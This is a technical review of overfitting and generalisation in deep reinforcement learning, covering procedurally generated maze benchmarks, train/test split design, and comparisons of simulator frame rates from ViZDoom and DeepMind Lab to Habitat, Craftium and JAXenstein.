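Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents can memorise. Their agents moved around flat grid mazes, collecting objects that gave positive rewards and avoiding objects that gave negative ones. The best possible return in every maze was 2.1. The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, while a separate copy of each agent played held-out mazes without contributing to the learning.

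They then repeated the experiment, but gave each object in a training maze a 50 per cent chance of having its reward reversed, so that a normally good object became a bad one. The reversals were the same every time the agent returned to that maze. There was no general rule to learn, so an agent could do well only by recognising the maze and recalling which of its objects were good. The test mazes kept their normal rewards.

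The table shows the results for the simplest type of maze, averaged over the three best agents with a convolutional network.

| Training mazes | Normal: training | Normal: test | Flipped: training | Flipped: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all four groups had perfect training scores, but their test scores ranged from just below zero to perfect. With flipped rewards, the agents memorised 1,000 mazes almost completely, and a larger network raised the training score on 10,000 mazes from 1.2 to 1.6.

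Zhang and colleagues also tried two of the standard Atari precautions, sticky actions and random starting positions. Using them during training did not stop agents from memorising mazes with flipped rewards, although random starts improved test scores a little. They also failed to detect existing overfitting, because agents that did badly in new mazes still scored highly when they replayed their training mazes with sticky actions or from random starting positions.

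The Brute failed under sticky actions on Atari because it couldn't recover from a mistimed move, but a neural network that takes the grid as input can. A repeated action leaves it one square off course in a maze it was trained on. DQN's steady scores under sticky actions therefore show that it responds to the screen, but they don't show that it could play a different level.

Randomness during training can still improve an agent's scores on new levels, though only a separate test set can reveal the improvement. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) found that replacing some of an agent's actions with random ones raised these scores more than several standard remedies for overfitting did, although these agents also trained for longer than most of the others.

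### From 100 levels to 128,000

Cobbe and colleagues studied larger training sets using CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game they designed. The character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The researchers trained agents on 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes.

They repeated the experiment with RandomMazes, in which the agent looks down on a randomly generated maze and sees only the 9 × 9 grid of squares around itself. The agent has 500 steps to reach the goal. Both sets of agents in the table used the same type of vision network, and the maze agents also had an LSTM. The figures are success rates in per cent.

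| Training levels | CoinRun: training | CoinRun: test | RandomMazes: training | RandomMazes: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 32,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 93.1 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

In CoinRun, the gap between training and test performance had almost closed by 4,000 training levels. In RandomMazes, it was still 11.7 points at 16,000 levels and 5.5 points at 32,000, and it disappeared only at 128,000. Cobbe and colleagues describe the RandomMazes gap at 20,000 levels as sizeable.

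The number of training levels an agent needs also depends on its network. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, the network in the table solved 80.3 per cent of test levels, while a smaller one solved 70.5 per cent.

An agent can score as well on test levels as on training levels and still have more to learn. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant of CoinRun, the agent has to collect several coins scattered around a larger level. With 25,600 training levels, the average return was 12.2 on both training and test levels. With an unlimited supply of training levels, the average test return rose to 15.9, and training scores rose too. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger set contains more easy levels, where an agent can learn skills it needs for the hard ones.

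### Why 256 mazes seemed to be enough

Beeching and colleagues chose the size of their training set by running a similar study in Labyrinth. They trained agents on 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 mazes and tested them on the same 64 held-out mazes. With 16 and 64 training mazes, test scores rose at first and then fell as the agents overfitted. With 256 and 1,024, test scores levelled off at the same value, and the researchers concluded that 256 mazes were enough.

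This is compatible with 20,000 mazes being too few in RandomMazes, because the two studies used different standards. Beeching and colleagues tested whether adding mazes would raise the test score, while Cobbe and colleagues tested whether training and test scores were equal. By the second standard, 256 mazes were not enough in ViZDoom either, since a gap of 5.1 points remained in 11 × 11 labyrinths.

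But the difference in standards doesn't explain everything. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 mazes raised the test score by almost 10 points in RandomMazes, while a fourfold increase from 256 to 1,024 made no visible difference in Labyrinth.

An agent trained for 256 million steps on 16,000 RandomMazes overfits more than a ViZDoom agent trained on 200 million observations across 256 mazes. The RandomMazes agent gets only 16,000 observations per maze, while the ViZDoom agent gets about 780,000, so more practice in each maze cannot explain the difference.

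A more likely explanation is that the mazes in RandomMazes are easier to recognise. Identifying one of 16,000 mazes takes only 14 bits of information (2¹⁴ = 16,384), and a single map of the surrounding 81 squares can often provide that. A first-person image shows a few walls, which look different from every angle and may resemble walls in many other mazes.

Memorising is probably also less useful in Labyrinth. The algorithm behind RandomMazes leaves only one route between any two places, so knowing it in advance saves the agent from long dead ends. The ViZDoom mazes contain loops, so an agent that explores sensibly has several ways to reach the exit. Nobody has tested either explanation by changing only the viewpoint or only the number of loops.

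The figure of 256 therefore comes from one agent in one scenario. Beeching and colleagues used it for the other three scenarios without repeating the study, although Find and return has larger gaps than Labyrinth at every size. More training mazes might well improve scores there.

Procgen, the suite of 16 two-dimensional games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), deliberately fixes the number of training levels. Agents train on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode, or 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode, and are tested on levels drawn from everything the generator can produce. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that PPO has significant gaps between training and test performance in all 16 games. These training sets are small enough for agents to overfit, so researchers can compare methods for preventing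 it.

Memory Maze generates a new maze for every episode. Agents almost never see the same maze twice, so even their training scores come from mazes they haven't seen.

### Inside and outside the training distribution

In all the splits described so far, the same generator produces the training and test configurations with the same settings. A good test score therefore shows that the agent can cope with new mazes of the same kind, but not how it would perform in a maze the generator would never produce.

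Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, tested this with four two-dimensional arcade games, each with a level generator and five human-designed levels. In Frogs, a version of Frogger, an agent trained on generated levels of increasing difficulty won 57 per cent of new generated levels at the highest difficulty but none of the human-designed levels. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems and dodges bullets, an agent trained only on generated levels of the highest difficulty averaged 32 points on new levels of that kind and between 22 and 44 on the human-designed ones.

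The researchers then converted 1,000 generated levels for each game into lists of numbers and plotted them on a two-dimensional map with the human-designed levels. In Solarfox, the human-designed levels fell inside groups of generated ones. In Frogs, one human-designed level was a distant outlier because it had a river in the starting row, which the generator never produced. The other four were close to a small group of generated levels, so the map doesn't fully explain why the agent failed on them too.

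When configurations differ in a measurable way, researchers can be more specific about how far the test set lies from the training set. For an agent trained in mazes of 7 × 7 and 11 × 11 cells, a 9 × 9 maze requires interpolation between the training sizes, and a 13 × 13 maze requires extrapolation beyond them. Beeching and colleagues' main results involve neither, because they trained and tested a separate agent at each size.

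When more than one factor varies, an agent can also meet familiar values in a new combination, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. If the small training mazes all had brick walls and the large ones all had wooden walls, a large maze with brick walls would test this. An agent that had learned to treat brick as a sign of a small maze might stop searching too soon.

Some factors, such as wall texture, have no natural order. No texture lies between brick and wood, so a new texture is simply an unseen value. Kirk and colleagues consider this the hardest kind of generalisation, and see no reason to expect a standard agent to handle such a value correctly unless it has some prior knowledge or can adapt during the episode.

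### The limits of purely procedural generation

Procedural generation provides the many configurations that agents need, but Kirk and colleagues argue that a benchmark should not rely on it alone. In a purely procedural environment, a single random seed determines the layout, colours and object positions together, so a researcher cannot generate the same maze with different walls. The only real choice is how many seeds to use for training.

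A held-out split that changes several things at once can show that an agent does worse on new configurations, but not which change caused the drop. An agent that fails in a new maze may have relied on a familiar route, failed to recognise the exit in a new colour or searched in the wrong area. A researcher working on one of these problems could not measure progress on it separately.

Kirk and colleagues propose combining a generator with factors the researcher controls. The generator fills in details such as the exact position of each wall, while the researcher sets the maze size, the colours or the number of objects. The four ViZDoom scenarios already have some such controls, but the published test varies only the seed. Animal-AI goes further by repeating earlier tasks in new colours.

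### A held-out visual theme in Obstacle Tower

*Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) introduced a 3D environment that holds out one visible factor. The agent, seen in third person, climbs a tower floor by floor and has to avoid hazards, solve puzzles and find keys for locked doors before time runs out. A generator creates the floor plans, and each floor's visual theme determines its textures and object shapes.

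The researchers define three tests. In the easiest, the agent plays a single tower that it may have trained on. For "weak generalisation" it trains on 100 towers and plays five new ones, five times each. For "strong generalisation" the new towers also have a new theme. The agent trains on the Ancient and Moorish themes and plays towers with the Industrial theme. The table gives the average number of floors completed.

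| Player | Fixed tower | New towers | New towers, new theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |
| Rainbow, trained on 1 tower | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on 100 towers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| PPO, trained on 1 tower | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| PPO, trained on 100 towers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The Rainbow agent trained on one tower did best on that tower and poorly on new ones, as expected if it had memorised the route. Training on 100 towers more than tripled its score on new ones. This advantage almost vanished when the theme changed, which Juliani and colleagues take as a sign that the agents' vision is very brittle.

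People also completed 40 per cent fewer floors with the new theme, so the Industrial towers may have been harder in themselves. But Rainbow's score fell by 76 per cent, which still suggests that the new appearance affected it more than it affected people. PPO's results provide little evidence either way, because PPO completed only about one floor on average even in new towers with familiar themes.

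### Changing two factors at once in DeepMind's memory tasks

DeepMind's memory suite tests both interpolation and extrapolation. Fortunato, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, built 13 tasks, including 3D mazes, a spot-the-difference game with two rooms, and a simulated psychology laboratory that the agent sees in first person. Each task has a scale, such as the size of the arena or the length of a delay, and a stimulus, such as a set of colours or images.

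Agents train at a small and a large scale. The two held-out versions use a medium scale, which the researchers call interpolation, and an extra-large scale, which they call extrapolation. Both versions also have a new stimulus. In most of the navigation tasks, for example, the training arenas measure 10 × 10 and 20 × 20, and the test arenas measure 15 × 15 and 25 × 25. The goal is always in the north-west or south-east quarter during training and in one of the other two quarters during testing.

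The researchers' main agent combined an LSTM with an external store of past observations and learned to predict what it would observe next. The table compares its average rewards with people's in three navigation tasks.

| Task | Player | Training | Medium | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible goal, fixed buildings | Agent | 32.5 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| | People | 23.6 | 23.5 | 14.3 |
| Invisible goal, fixed buildings | Agent | 30.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
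| | People | 17.4 | 12.4 | 4.9 |
| Visible goal, generated maze | Agent | 546 | 41 | 14 |
| | People | 364 (small), 104 (large) | 198 | 86 |

The agent beat people in the training arenas with buildings but lost badly to people in the medium ones. A medium arena should not be difficult for an agent that has mastered smaller and larger ones, so the change in size is unlikely to be the main reason it lost. The agent had probably learned which areas could contain the goal and kept searching those areas. In the generated mazes, the goal was always in the northern half during training and in the southern half during testing. Varying the walls would not have discouraged the agent from favouring the north.

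We can't confirm this from the published scores because the arena's size and the goal's location changed together. A small arena with the goal in a new quarter would have isolated the effect of location, and a medium arena with the goal in a familiar quarter would have isolated the effect of size. Fortunato and colleagues left out such combinations because they thought the results would be hard to interpret in terms of generalisation. However, these tests would have been the most informative for diagnosing a failure.

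The split labels can also be misleading. In two of the laboratory tasks, the "interpolation" version has 40 trials per episode, which doesn't fall between the training values because both training versions have 50.

Not every task produced a gap. In one laboratory task, the agent has to remember which direction goes with each image. With images it had never seen, the main agent scored 39.99 out of 40 in the medium version and 74.3 out of 75 in the extra-large one. The external store suited this task well because exact matching was enough.

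The main agent's human-normalised score, averaged over all 13 tasks, was 93 per cent in training, 56 per cent at medium scale and 53 per cent at extra-large scale. Most of the loss therefore occurred at medium scale, where the agent did not have to extrapolate in scale.

### Conditions for a sound split

Zhang and colleagues recommend separate validation or test configurations, drawn from the same distribution as the training set, even for environments with plenty of randomness. A careful study needs both. Researchers use the validation configurations to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and run the final agent on the test configurations only after fixing those choices.

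Without this separation, researchers can mistake luck for progress. Suppose ten versions of an agent are equally good but fail in different mazes, so that each score has an independent standard error of 5 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 7.7 points above the versions' true level. If the researchers use the test mazes to pick the best version, their published result will include this overestimate.

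Fortunato and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting each agent's held-out scores from the point when its training score was highest. This keeps the test set out of the decision, but unlike a validation set, it can't detect when more training begins to harm generalisation, as happened for the ViZDoom agents with 16 and 64 mazes.

The test set should also contain no near-duplicates of training configurations. Different seeds can produce the same maze; a 3 × 3 maze without loops, for example, has only 192 possible wall layouts. Larger mazes rarely repeat exactly, but a memorised route may still succeed in a mirror image or in the same layout with one object moved. Researchers can compare layouts directly, and maps like those of Justesen and colleagues can help find test levels that are unusually close to training levels.

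Training and test configurations should be equally hard unless the study is about difficulty. Researchers can check this by running human players, random agents and oracles on both sides of the split, as with the human scores in Obstacle Tower. When a test deliberately changes several factors, researchers should change each one separately before combining them.

Results also depend on which training configurations are used. Cobbe and colleagues generated a new training set for each of their five CoinRun runs, so their error margins include variation between training sets. Error margins from runs that change only the starting weights leave this variation out.

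Even a careful split within each game can't prevent researchers from designing a method around the games they know. The organisers of the 2020 Procgen competition therefore evaluated the entries on four additional games they had created, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021). If an agent has been pretrained on other data, researchers also need to check that data for the test configurations.

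## How simulators are compared on difficulty, duration, extensibility and frame rate

Agents need hundreds of millions of observations to learn tasks like the ViZDoom scenarios, so an experiment can take a day or most of a year depending on the simulator's speed. Beeching and colleagues compared eight first-person simulators in 2019 before choosing one. All except ViZDoom and DeepMind Lab show building interiors. Gibson and Matterport use 3D scans of real buildings, while AI2-THOR uses interiors designed by artists.

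| Simulator | Difficulty | Duration | Extendable | Realistic | Scenarios | Frames per second, one CPU core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViZDoom | Simple | Short | Yes | No | 8 | 3,000+ |
| DeepMind Lab | Complex | Long | Yes | No | 30 | 200+ |
| HoME | Simple | Short | No | Yes | 45,000 | 200+ |
| Habitat | Simple + text | Short | No | Yes | 45,662 | 200+ |
| MINOS | Simple | Short | No | Yes | 90 | 100+ |
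| Gibson | Simple + text | Short | No | Yes | 572 | 50+ |
| Matterport | Simple + text | Short | No | Yes | 90 | 10+ |
| AI2-THOR | Simple | Short | No | Yes | 32 | 10+ |

Several of these entries are now badly out of date, and some were open to dispute at the time.

### Difficulty and duration

Beeching and colleagues label simulators "simple" or "complex" and "short" or "long" based on their own judgement of the tasks that came with each one, and they do not define these terms. They label ViZDoom simple and short, yet they built an eight-item scenario on it that their agent almost completely failed. Difficulty and duration therefore depend on the scenario, and one simulator can host both easy and hard scenarios.

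The "Scenarios" column counts tasks for some simulators and buildings, or configurations, for others. ViZDoom's 8 scenarios and DeepMind Lab's 30 are tasks, while HoME's 45,000 are buildings in which an agent may do the same task every time. Habitat's 45,662 is the sum of the figures for HoME, Gibson and Matterport, probably because Habitat can load buildings from other collections.

The simplest measure of duration is the maximum number of steps in an episode. Labyrinth allows 525 decisions with a frame skip of four, and Habitat's standard navigation task allows 500. *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation* (2026), which uses AI2-THOR, allows only 40.

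A limit does not show how long the task takes, so *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) also ran an oracle that always follows the shortest path to the goal. It needed a median of 90 actions in Matterport's buildings and 60 in Gibson's, so the limit of 500 leaves plenty of room for mistakes.

Differences in step size also affect the comparison. Each action in Habitat moves the agent 25 centimetres or turns it by 10 degrees, so a right-angle turn takes nine actions. In ViZDoom with a frame skip of four, an agent makes about nine decisions per second of game time, whichever actions it chooses.

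Savva and colleagues measure how hard an episode is to navigate by dividing the length of the shortest walkable path by the straight-line distance to the goal. If the goal is 5 metres away behind a wall and the shortest path around it is 15 metres, the ratio is 3. The ratio accounts for detours, but not for the difficulty of recognising an object or remembering a place.

A better measure for memory tasks is the number of steps between when the agent last sees a piece of information and when it has to use it. This number can reach about 1,000 in the version of Two colour correlation with the disappearing totem. In Habitat's navigation task, idealised GPS and compass sensors give the agent the goal's position at every step, so it never has to remember that position, however long the episode lasts.

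### Extensibility

*ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) lists each platform's tools for extending it, which is more useful than a yes or no. ViZDoom has free visual editors for drawing maps and a scripting language for rules and rewards. DeepMind Lab uses Lua, a widely used scripting language, and works with the original Quake editor, which Wydmuch and colleagues call burdensome. A maze benchmark needs a lot of randomised level geometry, and they concede that such scenarios can take more work in ViZDoom than in DeepMind Lab.

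Researchers can extend a simulator by adding new places or new rules, but the 2019 table doesn't separate the two in its "no" entries for extensibility. Habitat is marked "no", although it came with a library for defining new tasks. AI2-THOR is also marked "no", but researchers later used it to build a generator that can produce any number of houses.

Extensibility can be measured by how much code a new task requires. *Craftium* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2025) presents a platform for building 3D worlds out of blocks, as in Minecraft. Each example environment pictured in the paper took at most 160 lines of code, including comments and blank lines. The script for a tree-chopping task is under ten lines long. It gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent digs out a block that belongs to a tree, and ends the episode if the agent dies.

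Line counts favour platforms with many ready-made parts. Craftium's examples all use add-ons that volunteers wrote for Luanti, the open-source game engine Craftium is built on, and the line count excludes that code.

Tao and Konidaris (2026), in *JAXenstein*, let researchers define a maze by typing it. In the following map, S is the starting point, r a red key, R a red door that needs the key, and G the goal:

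```
#######
#S...r#
###R###
#....G#
#######
```

The program turns this into a first-person world, so a new layout takes a minute to make. But a new kind of rule, such as a totem whose colour decides which objects are good, would still need programming.

### What a frame rate leaves out

Simulators run much more slowly at higher resolutions. Wydmuch and colleagues measured 7,000 frames per second for ViZDoom at 160 × 120 pixels and 2,500 at 320 × 240, on one processor thread. Habitat's speed fell from 4,093 frames per second at 128 × 128 to 848 at 512 × 512. Adding a depth image at 128 × 128 halved its speed to 2,050.

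Frame rate also depends on hardware. Wydmuch and colleagues report that DeepMind Lab runs at 100 frames per second on a CPU and 800 on a graphics processor (GPU), while the 2019 table lists "200+". The gap is larger for Habitat, whose developers report 4,093 frames per second, about 20 times the table's figure. The developers used one process and a GPU, while Beeching and colleagues counted frames per CPU core and gave no resolution for the table, so both figures could be correct under their own conditions.

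Running several copies of a simulator at once raises the total frame rate, but rarely in proportion to the number of copies. Five copies of Habitat on one GPU produced 10,592 frames per second, 2.6 times as many as one copy.

A total frame rate can also hide how slowly each copy of the simulator runs. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a contest for simulated household robots, reports simulation "faster than real time on one GPU". One second of simulated time is 30 steps, and six simulators together ran 33 steps per second. Each simulator ran only about 5.5, so a single episode took more than five times as long as it would in reality. The contest's official evaluation program also wasted 45 to 48 per cent of its steps because finished episodes had to wait for the slowest one in the batch.

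Resets can take up a large part of the time when episodes are short. If an episode has N steps, the simulator runs at f steps per second and each reset takes R seconds, the effective speed is

N / (N/f + R).

A simulator advertised at 1,000 steps per second averages only 333, a third of that figure, if episodes last 500 steps and each reset takes one second.

Reported frame rates can include skipped frames, which the simulator does not draw. Beeching and colleagues report 12,000 frames per second for their scenarios, including resets. With a frame skip of four, the simulator draws a quarter of these, so the agent receives 3,000 observations per second. When the agent also learns, the speed drops to 9,200 frames, or 2,300 observations, per second.

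Robot simulators have a similar ambiguity. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid robots in the home, the physics engine takes 20 steps for each decision the robot makes. With three small cameras, the simulator completes 210 to 278 decisions, or more than 4,000 physics steps, per second. The paper avoids confusion by stating the processor, the GPU, the number of copies and the kind of step. It also gives the speed without rendering (360 to 550 decisions per second) and times resets separately.

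Even a precise simulator speed does not determine how long training takes. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of robot-learning environments, splits the time per step into four parts:

t = t(physics) + t(rendering) + t(choosing actions) + t(updating the policy).

A faster renderer shortens only the time spent rendering. In the driving simulator *Pictura* (2026), switching to a renderer that was 13 to 16 times slower made a full round of training take only 2.1 to 3.0 times as long. Rendering must have taken up roughly a tenth of the training time with the fast renderer, so an even faster one would have saved little.

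### From frame rates to training time

One of Beeching and colleagues' training runs uses 200 million observations, which takes about 87,000 seconds, or 24 hours, at 2,300 observations per second. The table repeats this calculation for slower simulators, using their 2019 speeds. The last column gives the time for 48 runs, the number needed to train three agents at each of four difficulty levels in each of four scenarios.

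| Observations per second | Example | One run | 48 runs, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | ViZDoom, with learning | 24 hours | 48 days |
| 200 | DeepMind Lab | 11.6 days | 1.5 years |
| 50 | Gibson | 46 days | 6 years |
| 10 | AI2-THOR | 231 days | 30 years |

The comparison isn't quite fair because the ViZDoom figure comes from 16 parallel copies of the environment and includes learning, while the others are single-core speeds without learning. A laboratory with 100 cores could in principle cut the 231 days to just over two. Researchers did use more cores to make up for slow simulators, and IMPALA used up to 500. Beeching and colleagues wanted the work to be possible on about four cores and one mid-range GPU.

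Faster simulation can also change a study's conclusion. An earlier comparison in MINOS trained navigation agents for 5 million steps and found that a classical method, which builds a map and plans a route on it, did better than learning. Savva and colleagues trained for 75 million steps in Habitat and found that learning did better. Generating 75 million frames would take almost nine days at MINOS's speed of about 100 frames per second, but about two hours at 10,000 frames per second.

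### Craftium

Malagón and colleagues tested Craftium against ViZDoom and MineDojo, a research platform built on Minecraft. They ran three environments on each platform with random actions and no frame skip, on a machine with one GPU.

| Platform | Steps per second | Image size | Memory per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftium | 2,747 | 64 × 64 | 660 MB |
| ViZDoom | 2,092 | 320 × 240 | 84 MB |
| MineDojo | 72 | 64 × 64 | 1.7 GB |

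Craftium's 38-fold speed advantage over MineDojo is convincing because both rendered images of the same size. Malagón and colleagues attribute it partly to the programming languages and partly to Minecraft being a complete, closed-source game that researchers can't strip down. MineDojo also has to simulate a monitor, because Minecraft will not run without one.

Craftium's lead over ViZDoom is less meaningful, since ViZDoom drew almost 19 times as many pixels per frame. Malagón and colleagues used the larger size because ViZDoom's environments do not offer 64 × 64. However, the environments do offer 160 × 120, which made ViZDoom 2.8 times faster in the 2018 measurements. The same speedup here would bring ViZDoom to about 5,900 steps per second, more than twice Craftium's speed.

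Craftium is still fast for an environment that renders fully three-dimensional worlds, with caves, buildings and creatures. ViZDoom stores one floor height and one ceiling height for each point on the map, so it cannot have a bridge that the agent can walk both over and under. The agent also can't truly look up or down.

Craftium runs about 30 per cent slower in a landscape with forests and underground dungeons than in a flat one, and images of 512 × 512 reduce its speed by about 33 per cent. With 16 copies on 16 cores, it exceeds 12,000 steps per second. The figure for the ViZDoom scenarios is the same, but Craftium's counts rendered observations, so it represents four times as many observations per second.

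### JAXenstein and ray casting

JAXenstein is fast because it uses a much older drawing method, which the 1992 shooter Wolfenstein 3D made famous. Tao and Konidaris rewrote that game's engine in JAX, a programming library that can run both the environment and the learning algorithm on a GPU.

The method is called ray casting. For each column of pixels in the image, the program sends one ray from the agent's position across a flat map until it hits a wall. It then draws a vertical strip of wall in that column, which is taller the nearer the wall is. All the walls have the same height, so a single distance determines the whole strip. A 64 × 64 image therefore needs only 64 rays for its 4,096 pixels.

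The map consists of square tiles, so following each ray takes little computation. A wall can begin only at the edge of a tile, so the program jumps from one edge to the next and checks for a wall there. Following a ray for ten tiles along a corridor takes about ten checks, compared with a thousand if the program moved forward a hundredth of a tile at a time.

The same shortcuts limit what the worlds can contain. Everything must fit on a grid of tiles, and the engine can't draw stairs, jumps or differences in height. Objects are flat pictures. These limits matter little for mazes like those in Labyrinth, but they rule out a two-storey house.

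In the speed test, an agent took random actions on a desktop computer in each simulator's version of the same maze, My Way Home. JAXenstein ran about six times as fast as ViZDoom on a single core. JAXenstein drew its images at 64 × 64, while ViZDoom drew larger ones and then shrank them. Without the shrinking step, JAXenstein was about three times as fast, which implies that resizing took ViZDoom about as long as running and drawing the game.

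A researcher whose agent needs 64 × 64 images will see the sixfold difference, because the resizing takes time. The threefold difference is a better comparison of the two engines, but it still overstates JAXenstein's relative speed, because ViZDoom was drawing a larger and more detailed picture.

Tao and Konidaris also timed a million steps of training with a recurrent PPO agent. JAXenstein was again much faster, and ViZDoom crashed with more than 64 parallel copies. One agent's learning software was in JAX and the other's in PyTorch, so this test can't separate the simulator's share of the gain from the learning software's.

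### Photorealistic simulators since 2019

The slowest simulators in the 2019 table have improved the most. *ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) adds a house generator to AI2-THOR. The generator takes a specification such as "one bedroom, one bathroom, one kitchen and one living room", draws a floor plan, adds doors and lights, and furnishes the rooms. It made 10,000 houses in an hour on a workstation with four GPUs. The agent can pick up or open many of the objects, which is not possible in a static scan.

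At the time, AI2-THOR had 120 hand-made scenes, and HM3D, a collection of scanned buildings for Habitat, had 1,000. *SPOC* (2023), a study of robot navigation and object handling, used ProcTHOR to generate 191,568 houses. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay et al., 2026) brought together more than 230,000 indoor scenes, including offices, museums and cat cafés. Researchers can load them into several physics simulators, including MuJoCo.

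Comparing scene counts takes as much care as comparing frame rates. Kim and colleagues count one scene in Habitat 2.0, while Deitke and colleagues count 105. Both numbers are defensible because Habitat 2.0 has 105 arrangements of a single floor plan.

GPU-batched rendering has raised speeds further. The program draws the views of hundreds of agents in one operation instead of running many separate simulators, and the agents share stored walls and textures. *Large Batch Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports about 23,000 frames per second for scanned Gibson buildings. Drawing 512 views at a time was only 3.7 times faster than drawing one. Much of the gain in training speed came from the neural network, which could process larger batches because sharing the buildings left memory for more agents.

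| Simulator | Frames per second | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat, 2019 | 4,093 | 128 × 128, one process, one GPU |
| ProcTHOR, 2022 | 240 | Small houses, one process |
| ProcTHOR, 2022 | 1,427 | Small houses, 15 processes, one GPU |
| ProcTHOR, 2022 | 8,599 | Small houses, 120 processes, eight GPUs |
| Large-batch renderer, 2021 | About 23,000 | Rendering only, one GPU |
| Habitat, 2026 | 164 | 256 × 256, during navigation training, one GPU |

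The newest figure is among the lowest because it comes from a training run, whereas most of the others come from tests of the simulator alone. Generating 200 million frames would take about 39 hours at ProcTHOR's speed on one GPU, compared with 231 days at AI2-THOR's 2019 speed.

The highest published frame rates are for nearly empty scenes. *PyBatchRender* (2026) advertises up to a million frames per second, and MuJoCo Playground's comparison of simulators uses a pole balancing on a cart. Frame rates would be lower in a furnished house.

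*SPEAR* (2026), which uses the Unreal game engine, renders much larger frames than ViZDoom at a much lower rate, 73 frames per second at 1920 × 1080. That is about 150 million pixels per second, close to the 190 million that ViZDoom reached in 2018 at 320 × 240 on one processor thread. Much of the difference in frame rate therefore comes from the size of the picture, although SPEAR needs a modern GPU to reach this speed.

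Running thousands of copies of a simulator on a GPU can make results harder to reproduce. *GPUSimBench* (2026) tested widely used GPU-based robot simulators and found that runs with identical starting conditions differed noticeably. ViZDoom is fully deterministic when the game waits for the agent's decisions, so a researcher can replay an episode exactly.

Some researchers replace the simulator with a database. The AI2-THOR study with 40-step episodes stored information about every position and direction the agent could have in each room, then looked up the result of each action. This works only if the agent moves in fixed steps and nothing else in the room moves.

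### Speed or realism

Beeching and colleagues wanted a simulator with realistic images, many configurations, high speed and tasks that require reasoning. They could not have all four in 2019, so they gave up realism. They argued that researchers can study how agents reason in 3D separately from how to transfer those agents to real robots. Their agent's images were also too small to show fine detail.

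*CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) takes this argument further and gives up 3D as well. An agent that fails in Minecraft may have misread the image, steered badly, got lost or planned poorly, and its score doesn't show which. The paper therefore uses Crafter, a flat grid world with similar crafting and survival tasks. Crafter is fast enough to train two expert agents for 10 billion steps each. One copy of MineDojo, running at 72 steps per second, would need more than four years to generate 10 billion steps.

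Removing 3D makes failures easier to explain, partly because it removes some of the problem. This is a good reason to remove it when testing planning, but not when testing abilities such as first-person navigation.

The case for realistic simulators rests on how a trained agent performs on real images. *Habitat-GS* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by adding a second kind of scene to Habitat. Habitat's usual scenes are meshes, which are surfaces made of flat triangles with pictures stretched over them. The new scenes use Gaussian splatting, which represents a room as hundreds of thousands or millions of small, soft-edged blobs of colour and captures fine detail and reflections better. In a test, 88 people judged the splatted image more realistic than the mesh in 62 per cent of pairs. This clear but not overwhelming preference is more informative than a "yes" for realism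 in a comparison table.

Xia and colleagues trained five agents to walk to a given point, each for 50 million steps in 100 scenes. They tested the agents in new scenes of both kinds and on two sets of real videos. For the videos, they measured how often the agent chose the same action as the person filming took next, give or take one step. All figures are percentages.

| Training scenes | Success, mesh scenes | Success, splatted scenes | Agreement, researchers' own videos | Agreement, public videos |
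|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mesh | 59.0 | 61.3 | 55.6 | 20.4 |
| 80 mesh, 20 splatted | 60.2 | 73.4 | 58.8 | 24.4 |
| 50 mesh, 50 splatted | 61.8 | 78.1 | 59.9 | 29.6 |
| 20 mesh, 80 splatted | 59.6 | 79.6 | 61.2 | 28.3 |
| 100 splatted | 53.0 | 70.7 | 58.1 | 26.1 |

The agent trained only on meshes did worst on both sets of real videos. The agent trained only on splatted scenes did better on them but was still improving when training stopped, and three agents trained on a mixture of both scene types outperformed it in the splatted test scenes. Replacing 20 of the 100 mesh scenes with splatted ones raised success in splatted scenes by 12 points without lowering it in mesh scenes. A researcher may therefore be able to do most of the training in scenes that need fewer resources and add a smaller number of realistic ones.

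The experiment has limits. The splatted and mesh scenes show different buildings, so the layouts and furniture may explain part of the difference. The agent also controls nothing in the video test, so it can't get lost or recover from a mistake. The five agents had the same number of steps but not the same amount of time. Habitat drew mesh scenes at 164 frames per second and splatted ones at between 45 and 159, depending on the number of blobs, so 50 million frames take 3.5 days with meshes and up to 13 days with splats.

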